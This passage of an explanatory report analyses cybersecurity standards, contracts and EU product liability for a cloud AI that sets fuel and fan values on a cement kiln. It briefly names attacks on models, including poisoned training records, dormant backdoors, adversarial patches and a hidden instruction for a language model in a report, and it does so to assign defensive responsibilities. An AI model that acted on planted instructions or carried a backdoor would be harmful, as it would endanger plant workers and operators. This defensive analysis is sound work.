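None of these levels measures how easily someone can fool a model. A visitor with no knowledge of control systems could use a printed adversarial patch to mislead a robot's camera, even in a zone whose target is level 3. An operator should therefore not accept a controller's certificate as evidence about the AI that sends it setpoints.

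One rule in the series is very useful for industrial AI. According to ISAGCA, a plant must keep its essential functions, including basic control and the staff's ability to see and operate the equipment, even if the firewall at the edge of a zone closes completely. If the kiln's staff suspect an attack and cut the cloud link, the conventional controller must keep working without it. An integrator that makes the kiln dependent on the cloud breaks this rule, however good the AI is.

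The series gives less detail on how to build a conduit. *Security Aspects of Zones and Conduits in IEC 62443* argues that the architecture and implementation of conduits in particular need more discussion, and proposes its own principles. This is a weakness for the kiln because the conduit to the cloud is the plant's most exposed part.

### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) is voluntary and has 13 principles. The government published it after a consultation in which 80 per cent of respondents endorsed the plan, and intended it from the start as the basis of an international standard.

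That standard is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223. ETSI, a European standards body, published an earlier version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the current one, V2.1.1, as a full European Standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. The British technology trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the UK would soon update its code to match, and that ETSI was still developing a companion document on assessing compliance.

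Being a European Standard does not make EN 304 223 a harmonised standard for the AI Act. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation associated with it. Following the standard helps a developer work towards meeting Article 15 of the Act, but the developer cannot presume compliance from this alone.

The code and the standard use the same five groups. Developers create or adapt AI models and systems. System operators deploy AI in their own infrastructure or for others under contract. Data custodians control who may use the data and are responsible for its integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the AI. Affected entities are other people and technologies. Both documents define affected entities as those "not directly affected" by AI, which may be a drafting slip. Read literally,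 this definition excludes a worker injured by an explosion at the kiln.

ETSI lists who is primarily responsible for each principle.

| Primarily responsible | Principles |
|---|---|
| Developers | Document data, models and prompts (8) |
| Developers and system operators | Design for security (2), manage threats (3), enable human responsibility (4), secure the infrastructure (6), test (9), update (11), monitor (12), dispose of data and models safely (13) |
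| Developers, system operators and data custodians | Raise awareness (1), protect assets (5), secure the supply chain (7) |
| No role listed | Communicate with end-users and affected entities (10), though most of its requirements are for system operators |

Eleven of the 13 principles therefore have at least two responsible groups. The requirements under each principle are more precise, and distinguish "shall", which marks a requirement, from "should", which marks a recommendation. But developers and system operators share the central requirement on adversarial attacks, which is that they shall ensure AI systems withstand them. This again creates the problem of many hands, because each group can claim to have relied on the other.

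The roles also do not match the companies at the kiln one to one. The plant operator is a system operator and, because it controls the temperature archive, also a data custodian. The integrator is a system operator too, because it deployed the AI under contract. The developer may be another, because ETSI's definition, unlike the UK code's, includes whoever maintains the system after deployment. A requirement for "system operators" could therefore apply to all three companies, and ETSI does not specify how they should divide the work.

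The UK code gives the cloud host no role of its own, and only recommends that developers and system operators use their cloud contracts to support the requirements. The automation vendor may not have a role either, because the UK government says the code is unlikely to cover companies that sell AI models or components without helping to develop or deploy them. If the kiln's vendor put its own name on a high-risk AI system and resold it, the EU's AI Act would make the vendor the provider, but the UK code would probably not cover it.

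### What the AI standard requires on poisoning and testing

ETSI says that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It therefore requires developers who use public data to record where it came from, so that they can later find out whether a reported attack reached their model. The kiln's records come from a private archive, for which ETSI only recommends recording the source.

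Developers, data custodians and system operators shall all check and sanitise data in general, according to the access each has. They shall repeat this when they revise the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. Retraining the kiln's model on a year of new temperatures presumably counts, although a developer could argue that occasional, planned retraining is not "continuous".

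Developers must release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so an operator can use it to detect whether someone has replaced a model after its release. It does not help if the developer trained the model on a poisoned archive, because the released model will still match its hash.

Developers shall ensure that every model they release has gone through a security assessment. System operators shall then test the system before deploying it, with the developer's support. Both should use independent testers with relevant skills, and developers should share their findings. If a developer knows of a threat it cannot resolve, it shall tell the system operator, which shall tell the end-users. For example, if the kiln's developer knew that its model relied too heavily on a thermometer and could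 not fix the problem, it would have to tell the system operator, which would have to tell the control-room staff.

ETSI doesn't specify which attacks the tests must include or set a pass mark. A developer that tested only the login page would struggle to claim that its model withstands adversarial attacks, but it could claim to have tested the model whether it tried ten altered readings or ten thousand. A single required number is unlikely to suit chatbots, cameras and kilns, though a standard for a particular kind of equipment could set one. Until such a standard exists, the operator and the developer have to agree on the test themselves.

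ETSI says developers *should* treat a major update as a new version, test its security again and help system operators evaluate it, for example by giving them early access. It does not define "major", so it is unclear whether retraining counts. The code around the kiln's model may be identical before and after retraining, so a software engineer could honestly call the update minor even if the new version calls for 3 per cent more fuel.

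### Where the line falls in the cloud

Cloud companies publish shared-responsibility tables that show which security tasks they do and which they leave to the customer. The division depends on what the customer buys. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents computing capacity and installs its own software. With platform as a service, the cloud company also runs the operating system, and with software as a service it runs the application too. This table follows the definitions in the IEC specification.

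| What needs securing | Infrastructure as a service | Platform as a service | Software as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical servers and network | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| Operating system | Customer | Supplier | Supplier |
| Application | Customer | Customer | Supplier |
| User settings | Customer | Customer | Customer, within limits |

The kiln involves two such purchases. Suppose the developer rents infrastructure from the cloud host, and the plant operator buys software as a service from the developer. The developer then has to keep the operating system up to date as the host's customer and secure the application as the operator's supplier. The host's table does not mention the plant operator. If the operator found that table online and took "customer" to mean itself, it would think it had to update an operating system it cannot access.

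A retrained model does not fit neatly into any row of these tables. They usually leave the customer responsible for its own data, and under software as a service they make the supplier responsible for the application. Retraining makes the customer's data part of the application, since last year's temperatures now determine how the application behaves. After an attack on the archive, the operator and the developer could therefore each use the table to blame the other.

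The tables also describe a service that stays the same until the customer buys a different one. But the kiln's model can change a great deal while the contract, the servers and the login page stay the same. ETSI (2026) recognised a similar problem when it announced TS 104 008, a method for continuous assessment. It said that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that their developers update and retrain.

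The table also omits the developer's other customers. If the developer trains one model on records from several cement plants, a poisoned archive at one plant can change the setpoints at another, even if the second plant has done everything its own table required.

CISA recommends that cloud providers document their security obligations for AI in detail, in addition to the usual shared-responsibility model. The kiln's operator needs documents from both the host and the developer, because the host could document who may replace the model file on its servers, but only the developer could document how it checks the data before retraining.

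The IEC specification instead has the operator decide whether a cloud service is trustworthy. The operator lists the properties it needs, such as availability and integrity, and verifies them at the start and repeatedly afterward. It should require more of a service that helps control the process than of one that only produces reports. This is sensible, and it leaves the decision to the company that suffers the loss. But the techniques IEC describes mainly establish that a service is authentic, and a model would pass that check even if its developer had trained it on poisoned records.

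### Is IEC 62443 enough?

Some people in the industry think plants already have the standard they need. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a former president of ISA, argues that a plant following IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI", meaning AI built into control products. He says zones and conduits block all communication the plant has not explicitly allowed, so the AI can't communicate outside its zone without permission. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controls, similarly says in the article that AI does not fundamentally change how to manage cybersecurity.

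Some evidence for this view comes from an IBM study cited in the article. In it, 13 per cent of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97 per cent of those lacked proper access controls for AI. These were mostly ordinary failures that a plant following IEC 62443 should have avoided. However, the breaches happened in business systems, and the figures probably undercount attacks on models themselves, because an organisation is much more likely to notice a stolen login than a subtly altered input.

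Sean Tufts of Claroty, which sells OT security products, is more cautious in the same article. He points out that engineers did not originally design control systems with modern AI in mind, and recommends validating outside models before a plant uses them. Isolation is not a substitute for this validation, because a backdoor can stay dormant in a model inside a well-protected zone until something triggers it.

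Isolation stops several serious attacks. An intruder on the office network cannot reach a detector in the controller if no conduit leads there, and a hijacked AI cannot attack equipment outside its zone. Isolation also keeps a vendor's embedded AI from sending plant data to the internet unnoticed. CISA notes that some OT devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work, so operators should check before buying whether blocking the connection would disable a feature they are paying for.

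But an attack can also arrive by a permitted route. Someone can cool the kiln's thermometer without sending anything through a firewall, and the false reading then travels from an authorised sensor over an approved conduit. Permitted traffic can also include an archive that a dishonest employee altered before the plant exported it, or a contractor's report containing a hidden instruction for a language model.

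The kiln's AI also differs from the embedded AI that Reynolds had in mind, because it is outside the plant and needs a conduit to the controller to do its job. Limiting the conduit to two numbers does not make it safe, because it could still carry a dangerous fuel setpoint.

IEC 62443 covers more than isolation. Part 3-3 requires control systems to validate the content of inputs that directly affect their actions, which supports capping setpoints. A risk assessment under Part 3-2 could include a cooled thermometer if a participant raised it, but the series does not require this. It also contains no method for testing how a model responds.

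The AI standard could fill this gap, but it draws mainly on experience with IT. Its examples include scraped web pages, prompts and programming interfaces. It requires system operators to deliver security updates to end-users, but doesn't address a kiln that cannot stop until its next planned shutdown. It also requires developers and system operators to give an AI only the permissions it needs on other systems, which would restrict the kiln's AI to the fuel and the fan. But the AI needs permission to change the fuel, and the standard doesn't require a limit on how much it may change it. The standard mentions guardrails, or fixed limits on an AI's outputs, only as something developers should document.

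Reynolds's claim is therefore reasonable for an AI that only gives advice, sits inside a locked zone and reads sensors that outsiders cannot reach, but it is too optimistic for the kiln. Following IEC 62443 would greatly reduce the number of people who could attack the kiln's AI and the damage they could do elsewhere in the plant. The operator would still need another way to check the setpoints, such as a second thermometer.

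### A responsibility table for the kiln

The next table divides 15 tasks among the kiln's five companies. "A" marks the one company that is accountable if nobody does the task, and "H" marks those that have to help. This division is a proposal, based on who has the ability and knowledge to do each task. The last column shows whether IEC 62443, ETSI's standard or an ordinary cloud table already assigns the task. "Partly" means the document assigns it to several parties or covers only some cases.

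| Task | Developer | Cloud host | Vendor | Integrator | Operator | Does a standard assign it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide how much risk to accept | H | | | H | A | Yes, IEC 62443 |
| Map every route from the cloud to the controller | H | H | H | H | A | Yes, IEC 62443 |
| Configure the conduit to pass only approved data | | | H | A | H | Yes, IEC 62443 |
| Build a secure controller and supply patches | | | A | | H | Yes, IEC 62443 |
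| Keep the kiln running if the cloud link closes | | | H | A | H | Yes, IEC 62443 |
| Secure the physical servers | | A | | | | Yes, cloud table |
| Control who can edit the temperature archive | | | | H | A | Yes, ETSI |
| Check the archive's contents before retraining | A | | | | H | Partly, ETSI |
| Test the model against altered readings | A | | | | H | Partly, ETSI |
| Keep an earlier model ready to restore | A | H | | | H | Partly, ETSI |
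| Warn other customers about a poisoned model | A | | | | H | Partly, ETSI |
| Make the controller enforce caps on setpoints | | | H | A | H | Partly, IEC 62443 |
| Choose the caps | H | | H | H | A | No |
| Approve a retrained model | H | H | | | A | No |
| Compare the kiln with an independent measurement | | | | H | A | No |

The three tasks that no standard assigns all depend on knowing this particular kiln. A standards committee cannot decide how much extra fuel an old lining will survive or whether to approve a retrained model, but it could require someone to make and record those decisions. ETSI recommends that developers help system operators evaluate changes, but does not require anyone to approve the new version before it is used. CISA's guidance recommends, but does not require, checking an AI against other sensors.

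The developer is accountable for checking the archive because it is the last company that can keep bad records out of the model, and it can build one check and use it for every customer. It may also have kept last year's copy for comparison. This is the most contestable entry, since the records belong to the operator, who knows the kiln better. The operator explains changes that look suspicious, such as a drop in temperature after a repair, and remains accountable for who can edit the archive.

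ETSI recommends that system operators be able to restore a known good state. The plant operator can restore its own archive but not a model it has never held, so the table assigns restoring the model to the developer. The developer is also responsible for warning its other customers, because nobody else knows who they are. ETSI's standard requires the developer to tell system operators about threats it *cannot* resolve, so if it retrained the model without telling anyone, another plant might never learn that it had run on poisoned setpoints for a month.

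The table makes the operator accountable for six tasks, more than any other company, but none of them requires it to understand a neural network. The developer is accountable for four tasks, all of which require that knowledge. If the operator bought the AI through the automation vendor and has no agreement with the developer, it cannot enforce any of the developer's four tasks.

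## How do contracts move responsibility between the parties?

A contract can require the kiln's developer to do work that the standards only recommend, such as helping the operator evaluate each retrained model. But a supplier can also use the contract to limit how much it must pay if that work goes wrong.

A contract normally binds only the companies that sign it. If the operator buys the AI through the automation vendor, the vendor has to promise the operator that the developer's work will be done, and get a matching promise from the developer. Otherwise, the developer has to sign a separate agreement with the operator. The AI Act requires written agreements with suppliers only for high-risk AI, so the companies at the kiln probably have to arrange these agreements themselves.

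If a contract requires the developer only to "keep the AI secure", the two sides could disagree after an attack about whether it did. The operator could point to its ruined lining, and the developer to its passwords and encryption. A more precise term might, to use invented numbers, require the developer to test each new version before release on 500 recorded situations, with each temperature lowered by up to 5 °C, and send the operator the resulting fuel setpoints. If any setpoint rose by more than 2 per cent, the old version would stay in control. An engineer could then tell from the results whether the developer had kept its promise.

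*Cybersecurity in the Age of Industry 4.0*, the law firm Foley & Lardner's advice to manufacturers, recommends contracts that set out each vendor's security responsibilities and the consequences of neglecting them, and that let the manufacturer monitor the vendor's security. Instead of requiring a payment, a contract can keep the old model in control of the kiln if the vendor neglects its responsibilities. This protects the kiln immediately, whereas compensation arrives after the lining has failed.

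### Terms the agencies recommend

The December 2025 guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cybersecurity centre, lists six subjects for OT buyers to raise with vendors. The table's last column gives ways the kiln's operator could make each one checkable.

| Subject | What the agencies advise | A checkable version for the kiln |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded AI | Get explicit details of AI features | The vendor lists every AI feature and every value it can change |
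| Components | Get a software bill of materials and the supply chain of the models, including where they run | An updated list arrives with each new version |
| Bad advice | Have the vendor disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately | The vendor calls the control room within 24 hours |
| Plant data | Set a policy on where data goes and how the vendor encrypts and stores it | The developer needs written consent to use the records for other customers |
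| Connection | Ask whether the product can work on site or without constant access to a vendor's cloud | The integrator unplugs the link and shows what still works |
| Switching off | Give the operator control over turning AI features on and off | Staff can turn the AI off without calling anyone, and an update cannot turn it back on |

The vendor's duty to give notice of bad advice should apply whatever the cause. In Control Design's *AI introduces cybersecurity questions in industrial controls* (2025), Thomas Kuckhoff of the automation company Omron says most problems with factory data come from accidents such as dirty sensors and damaged cables. A vendor required to report only attacks could wait until it knew the cause, while the kiln kept overheating.

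Limiting the use of plant data would help contain a poisoned archive, but a developer can often build a better model from several plants' records. Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2026) let the company improve its products with information derived from customers' content if it combines that information so that nobody can identify the original. Combining the data protects customers' secrets, but the result can still contain false temperatures.

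An AI that runs in the cloud cannot meet a request to work without the cloud, but the operator can still insist that the kiln keeps working without it. Undated cloud terms from Siemens promise only commercially reasonable efforts to keep the service available 98 per cent of the time each month, which allows 14.4 hours of unplanned downtime in 30 days. Downtime from cyberattacks does not count towards that limit.

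### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components of a software product and how they depend on one another. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), buyers should request one for all kinds of software, including AI. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that AI and cloud software may need extra entries.

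In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the members' national cybersecurity agencies, published a list of entries for an AI bill of materials. Its 50 elements fall into seven groups: the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. They include a hash of the model file, the companies that trained the model, the origin of each dataset and measures of resistance to manipulation.

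A less obvious element of the bill of materials is a dataset's statistical properties, such as its mean. If the bill for the kiln's new model showed that one thermometer's average reading had fallen four degrees since the last version, somebody could ask why before the plant started using the model. A changed hash would not prompt that question, because the dataset's hash changes whenever the plant adds records.

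The G7 agencies considered an entry for how much an AI can decide on its own, but left it out. Such an entry would help buyers judge the damage a compromised system could do. The bill does have an entry for data flows between components and outside services, and the kiln's operator should make sure that it mentions the two setpoints going to the controller.

No entry in the bill of materials would reveal a backdoor. If an outside training service had planted one, the bill could still correctly list the service, the model's design and its data, and the hash would match the backdoored model. The bill becomes useful when someone discovers the same service's backdoor in another model, because the operator could then quickly find out whether its own model came from that service.

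Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, make a similar point about behaviour in general. A bill shows what a system contains but cannot fully capture what it is doing at a particular moment. They also note that many developers of the largest commercial models treat their training data as a trade secret. If the plant added a language model of this kind to read shift notes, the bill should list the origin of the training data as unknown, so that the buyer can see what is missing.

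Friedman and Leiserson criticise the G7 list because its "minimum" elements are not mandatory and some, such as "security controls", are open-ended. Until there is agreement on a real minimum, they suggest that contracts require suppliers to know what is in their products, answer questions about risks and record what they do not know. They acknowledge that the buyer then has to rely on the supplier's word. But this arrangement could suit a small plant better than a bill of materials that nobody there can interpret. Its engineer could ask, "Does our model use anything from this company?" and expect an answer within two days.

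### Tests, deadlines and audits

CISA also recommends regular red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. An operator may need permission for this. The 2026 Siemens AI terms prohibit customers from systematically collecting outputs or extracting information about a model, except through interfaces that Siemens makes available or authorises. Sending thousands of altered temperature readings to a model and recording its outputs could break that rule.

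A supplier may bar the operator from testing the model because a thief could use the same queries to copy it. The contract can instead allow testing on a separate copy, or the developer can run the tests on situations the operator supplies. Either way, the operator should receive the results, including any failures the developer has not yet fixed.

The agencies set no deadlines for patches or retraining, so the parties have to agree on their own. For the controller, the vendor might promise a temporary protection within five days of confirming a flaw and a patch within 30 days. The operator may have to wait for the kiln's next shutdown to install the patch, but the temporary protection should work until then.

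A contract should set a short deadline for restoring an earlier model, perhaps four hours, but the time allowed for retraining should begin only once the operator has checked its records. Otherwise, the developer might rush to train on unchecked records, which could do harm.

CISA allows operators to obtain proof that the AI vendor has conducted regular security audits instead of auditing the vendor themselves. This is sensible for a small plant, which would learn little from visiting a data centre. An ISO 27001 certificate covers the vendor's general management of information security, but the proof has to cover the model as well.

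CISA advises operators to cover incident response in their cloud contracts too. The developer could promise to preserve evidence and give the operator the relevant records in time for any report to the authorities. If some of those records are in the host's logs, the developer needs to save copies, because the operator may have no contract with the host.

### How suppliers limit what they owe

Siemens' *Universal Customer Agreement* (2024), which contains the standard terms for the company's software and cloud services, is a good example because Siemens is a major industrial supplier and many software companies use similar limits. A newer edition, *Universal Customer Agreement (UCA)* (2026), has applied since 13 April 2026, so buyers should check the current wording.

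Siemens caps its total liability for a subscription at the fees the customer paid for that product in the 12 months before the problem began. It accepts no liability for lost production, interrupted operations or lost profits. Suppose the kiln's operator buys the AI through the automation vendor for €120,000 a year on these terms. If an attack causes €1.5m in repairs and €2.5m in lost production, the operator can recover at most €120,000, or 3 per cent of its €4m loss.

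The cap applies even if the vendor was negligent, so it weakens the incentive that made a negligence rule work in the earlier example. With the operator's sensors in place, a vendor that omitted its €1,500 update could expect to pay €60,000 a year for attacks without the cap, but €1,800 with it. If half of all attacks were mistaken for drift, the €1,800 would fall to €900, and the vendor would save money by omitting the update.

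Suppliers still have a good argument for some cap. If 200 cement plants used the same poisoned model and each lost €4m, their losses would total €800m, while the supplier would earn €24m a year in fees. No company of that size could honestly promise to pay that much. A reasonable compromise is a separate, higher cap that applies to specified security failures and also covers lost production.

An "as is" clause means the supplier promises nothing about quality. In its 2024 terms, Siemens applies the clause to free products and to preview features, which it describes as not ready for production. A plant could be subject to such a clause if a vendor added a free preview of a fuel optimiser to the plant's existing software. The operator should not let a preview write to the controller, however well it performs.

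Siemens' 2026 terms for AI make the customer responsible for reviewing the AI's output for accuracy and suitability before relying on it. Read literally, this conflicts with letting an AI send setpoints to a kiln every few minutes without approval. The previous version, the *Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use* of September 2025, also excluded any warranty of accuracy or reliability. The 2026 version omits that exclusion, but the general agreement may still disclaim warranties that it does not expressly give.

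Indemnities can make the customer pay too. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, often from claims by outsiders. Under the 2024 agreement, Siemens indemnifies customers only for claims about intellectual property. Customers indemnify Siemens for claims relating in any way to their content, which includes the data they enter and the resulting output.

If an attacker poisoned the kiln's records and the shared model then caused damage at another plant, the supplier might ask the kiln's operator to cover that plant's claim. The undated Siemens cloud terms also require customers to indemnify Siemens against third-party claims if they use the service to run a "High Risk System". An operator should check whether its kiln counts as one before connecting anything.

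Responsibility can also depend on who provides the connection. Siemens' *Services Supplemental Terms* (2023) exclude Siemens' liability for the use of remote access that the customer provides, and require the customer to protect the link. An operator may still prefer its own link because it can close it, but under such terms it takes on this risk.

The developer faces similar terms from its cloud host. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, except to the extent that AWS's breach of the agreement caused it. If an intruder steals the developer's password and changes the kiln model, the host can hold the developer responsible, and the developer can rely on the liability cap in its contract with the operator. Most of the loss then stays with the operator, which has no customer to pass it to.

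The 2024 Siemens agreement excludes liability only where the law allows it. The agreement applies Swiss law if the Siemens company on the order is in Europe, and Swiss law does not let a company exclude liability for its own gross negligence in advance. The operator would still have to prove gross negligence, which is much harder than showing that the supplier made a mistake.

### Can a small plant negotiate?

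TermScout's *Siemens Universal Customer Agreement Review & Rating* calls the agreement's liability terms "100% Vendor Favorable" and notes that the customer's liability has no cap. Yet it rates the agreement balanced overall and ranks it among the 35 per cent of vendor agreements that most favour customers. TermScout sells such certifications to vendors, so its approval is not impartial. But if the ranking is roughly right, a small plant that rejects these terms may not find better ones elsewhere.

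Large buyers can use their own terms instead. evosoft's *Conditions of Purchase* (2025) exclude provisions on warranty, liability and restrictions of use in a supplier's other documents. Siemens owns evosoft, a software company, so the same group that limits its liability as a seller rejects such limits as a buyer. A multinational cement company might be able to impose its own terms on a small AI developer, but a plant with one control engineer probably couldn't.

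A small plant should first ask for terms that cost the supplier little, such as notice within 24 hours or permission to switch the AI off. Raising the liability cap is harder because it exposes the supplier to a large loss. Under the 2024 Siemens agreement, the signed order prevails over the standard terms, so the plant may be able to add a page to the order instead of renegotiating the whole contract.

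Model clauses would save each plant the cost of drafting its own. The EU has model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, and the AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to recommend voluntary terms for suppliers of high-risk systems. A cement trade association could adapt them to cover setpoints and retraining. Suppliers might prefer one familiar set of clauses to 30 different ones, but they could still refuse to sign.

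Joint purchasing puts more pressure on the supplier, who could lose several sales at once. It can also fund the €300,000 controller update discussed earlier, which no single operator would pay for. Eight plants could each agree to pay €37,500 if the other seven did too. In cement, such a group needs legal advice, because its members may be competitors. Under EU competition guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause concern if the group's combined share is no more than 15 per cent of both the buying and selling markets. Cement markets are often regional, so a group of nearby plants could exceed that limit. The plants should also avoid pooling their training data just because they bought the AI together.

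### Three clauses for the kiln

The following clauses assume that the operator has separate contracts with the integrator and the developer. The numbers are examples, and a lawyer would need to adapt the clauses.

The first clause is for the integrator:

> The integrator will set the controller to refuse any fuel or fan setpoint from the AI that is outside the operator's written limits or changes too quickly. At handover and after every change to the connection, the integrator will try to exceed the limits while the operator watches. Staff may disconnect the AI at any time, and the kiln must then run under conventional control.

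Suppose an intruder takes over the cloud server and sends a dangerous fuel setpoint. Without this clause, the integrator could say that it delivered the working connection the operator ordered. Under the clause, the controller should refuse the setpoint, and the integrator has broken a specific promise if it left a second route around the limits. But if the operator chose limits that were too wide for its old lining, the operator is at fault.

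The second clause is for the developer:

> Each month, the operator will send the developer a copy of that month's records. Before retraining, the developer will compare the archive with these copies and report every difference. The new model will run beside the old one for seven days, and will control the kiln only after the operator's process engineer approves it in writing. The developer will restore the previous model within four hours of a request.

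If an attacker later alters the archive, a developer that skipped the comparison will have broken its promise. If the developer reported the differences and the engineer approved the model without investigating, the operator would have a much weaker claim against the developer.

The third clause covers warnings, evidence and money:

> Either company will tell the other within 24 hours if it suspects that the AI has given dangerous setpoints at any plant, whatever the cause. The developer will keep its training records and version logs for 18 months, and give the operator any it needs within five working days. If the developer breaks this clause or the retraining clause, it will pay for the resulting repairs and lost production, up to €1m.

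Suppose the developer discovers poisoned records at another plant that uses the same model. This clause requires the developer to warn the operator, which can switch the kiln to conventional control the next day. If the developer stays silent and the lining fails as a result, the operator can claim up to €1m instead of €120,000. A developer with only €500,000 in assets could not pay that much, so the operator should ask for proof of insurance before signing.

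None of these clauses would make a supplier pay if every company had kept its promises and someone still cooled the kiln's thermometer. The setpoint limits might give staff time to notice, but if staff did not notice in time, the operator would bear the loss under the contracts.

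## Who pays when an attack succeeds?

The contracts at the kiln bind only the companies that signed them, so they cannot limit what an injured worker may claim. The worker relies on workplace accident insurance and product liability law. Whether the plant can recover its own losses depends mostly on its contracts, negligence law and its insurance.

### The accident

Suppose the plant is in the EU and buys a new controller and a new AI service from separate companies in January 2028. In May, an attacker exploits a flaw in the controller so that the readings it sends to the AI overstate the oxygen in the exhaust gas. The AI slows the exhaust fan to save fuel. Carbon monoxide builds up and explodes in the dust filter, burning a worker, breaking a neighbour's windows and stopping the kiln for six weeks.

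The automation vendor had known about the flaw for four months without issuing a patch. The developer had never tested whether one false reading could make the model starve the kiln of air. The operator's independent gas detector, which should have switched off the filter's high voltage, was out of service awaiting repair.

The amounts in this table are invented.

| Loss | Amount | Who pays first | Who may bear the cost in the end |
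|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's injury | €600,000 | Workplace accident insurer, for the losses it covers | Vendor and developer |
| Neighbour's windows | €10,000 | Neighbour or home insurer | Vendor and developer |
| Dust filter | €1.5m | Operator | Operator, its property insurer or a supplier at fault |
| Lost production | €2.5m | Operator | Operator, its property insurer or a supplier at fault |

### The worker's claim in Europe

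The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. It keeps strict liability, so a worker has to prove the injury, a defect in the product and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

Article 4 makes software a product, and the recitals include software that customers use over the cloud, so the kiln's developer is a manufacturer, as is the vendor. The cloud host's position is less clear. The directive does not cover services as such, but it treats a digital service as a component if a product cannot perform one of its functions without it and the product's manufacturer controls the connection. The host's servers might qualify because the AI cannot run without them. They worked properly in this accident, so the host probably owes nothing.

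A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, the foreseeable effect of connected products, and the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The controller's unpatched flaw is a strong example of a defect.

A defect in the AI is harder to prove, because nearly every neural network has some inputs that fool it, and the recitals state only that a vulnerability *can* make a product defective. The worker could argue that people are entitled to expect a model not to cut the air supply because of one reading that conflicts with all the others. A warning in the developer's manual alone would not defeat this argument, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

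Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm, so the vendor cannot defend itself by arguing that the attacker caused the explosion. *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, a Legal 500 article (2026), interprets the rule the same way for a hacker who exploits a vulnerability. The injured person's own fault can reduce the claim, but this worker did nothing wrong.

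The operator's broken detector should not reduce the worker's claim either, since the operator is also a third party. But national accident law may complicate this. In Germany, a statutory insurer pays for workplace injuries, and the worker generally cannot sue the employer unless the employer caused the accident intentionally. German courts have traditionally reduced a worker's claim against an outside company by the protected employer's share of the blame. It is unclear how this practice fits with Article 13.

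The vendor could also argue that nobody knew of the flaw when it sold the controller. A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect is a missing security update that it could have supplied. The vendor would have a much better defence if it had issued the patch and the operator had not installed it.

Another defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. It is unlikely to help the developer here, because researchers have published attacks on models for more than a decade, but it might if the attack were of an entirely new kind. Finland plans to keep excluding this defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so liability for the same attack could differ between countries.

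### Sharing the bill

If the vendor and the developer are both liable, Article 12 makes each liable for the whole €600,000. The worker can collect the full amount from the vendor, which can then seek a contribution from the developer under national law. This protects the worker if the developer has only €500,000 in assets. The accident insurer can take over the worker's claim up to the amount it has already paid.

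A liability cap in a contract does not limit the worker's claim, although it may affect how the companies divide the cost. The directive also lets a small software company and a manufacturer that builds in its software agree that the manufacturer will not recover the money from the software company. A small developer should ask for this term if the vendor sells the AI as part of its controller. The vendor would then pay for the developer's mistakes, so it would have a good reason to test the model before selling it.

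In this example, the vendor and developer sold their products separately. The vendor is responsible for a connected component only if it supplied the component or agreed to the connection, and making the connection technically possible does not count as agreement. The vendor is therefore liable for the flaw in its controller but not for a defect in the AI model.

An integrator could count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's involvement. If product safety law has a test for what counts as substantial, that test applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the hazard. Connecting an old kiln to an AI that can slow its fan might meet that test. The integrator would then be liable for the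 modified kiln, unless it proved that the defect was in a part the modification had not affected.

If the plant had built the AI for its own use, it would be the manufacturer, and the neighbour could claim from it on that basis. It is uncertain whether the worker could too, because Article 15 forbids national law to exclude a manufacturer's liability, while separate rules on accident insurance protect employers.

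### When the new rules apply

The directive covers products sold or first used from 9 December 2026. It originally said "after 9 December 2026", while the old rules covered products from before that date, so read literally, neither applied to a product first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

Older products stay under the old rules, which do not mention software. This is a problem in industry, where a controller may run for 20 years. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* advises that a substantial modification "or update" may bring an older product under the new rules. Under the directive, an update can do this only if it is a substantial modification. Routine retraining that the developer planned for probably does not qualify, but giving the AI control of the fan for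 the first time might.

A right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's first sale or use, unless the injured person has already started a case. A worker hurt by a 12-year-old controller would therefore have no claim under the directive unless somebody had substantially modified the controller in the meantime.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws, and many were late. Reed Smith reported in late summer 2026 that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counts only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Reed Smith's count is more convincing because the firm gives the number and date of the Lithuanian act.

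Germany published its new product liability law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had still not published a draft in early December, although the responsible department expected to meet the deadline.

If a country is late in putting a directive into national law, an injured worker generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. The worker would have to use the existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

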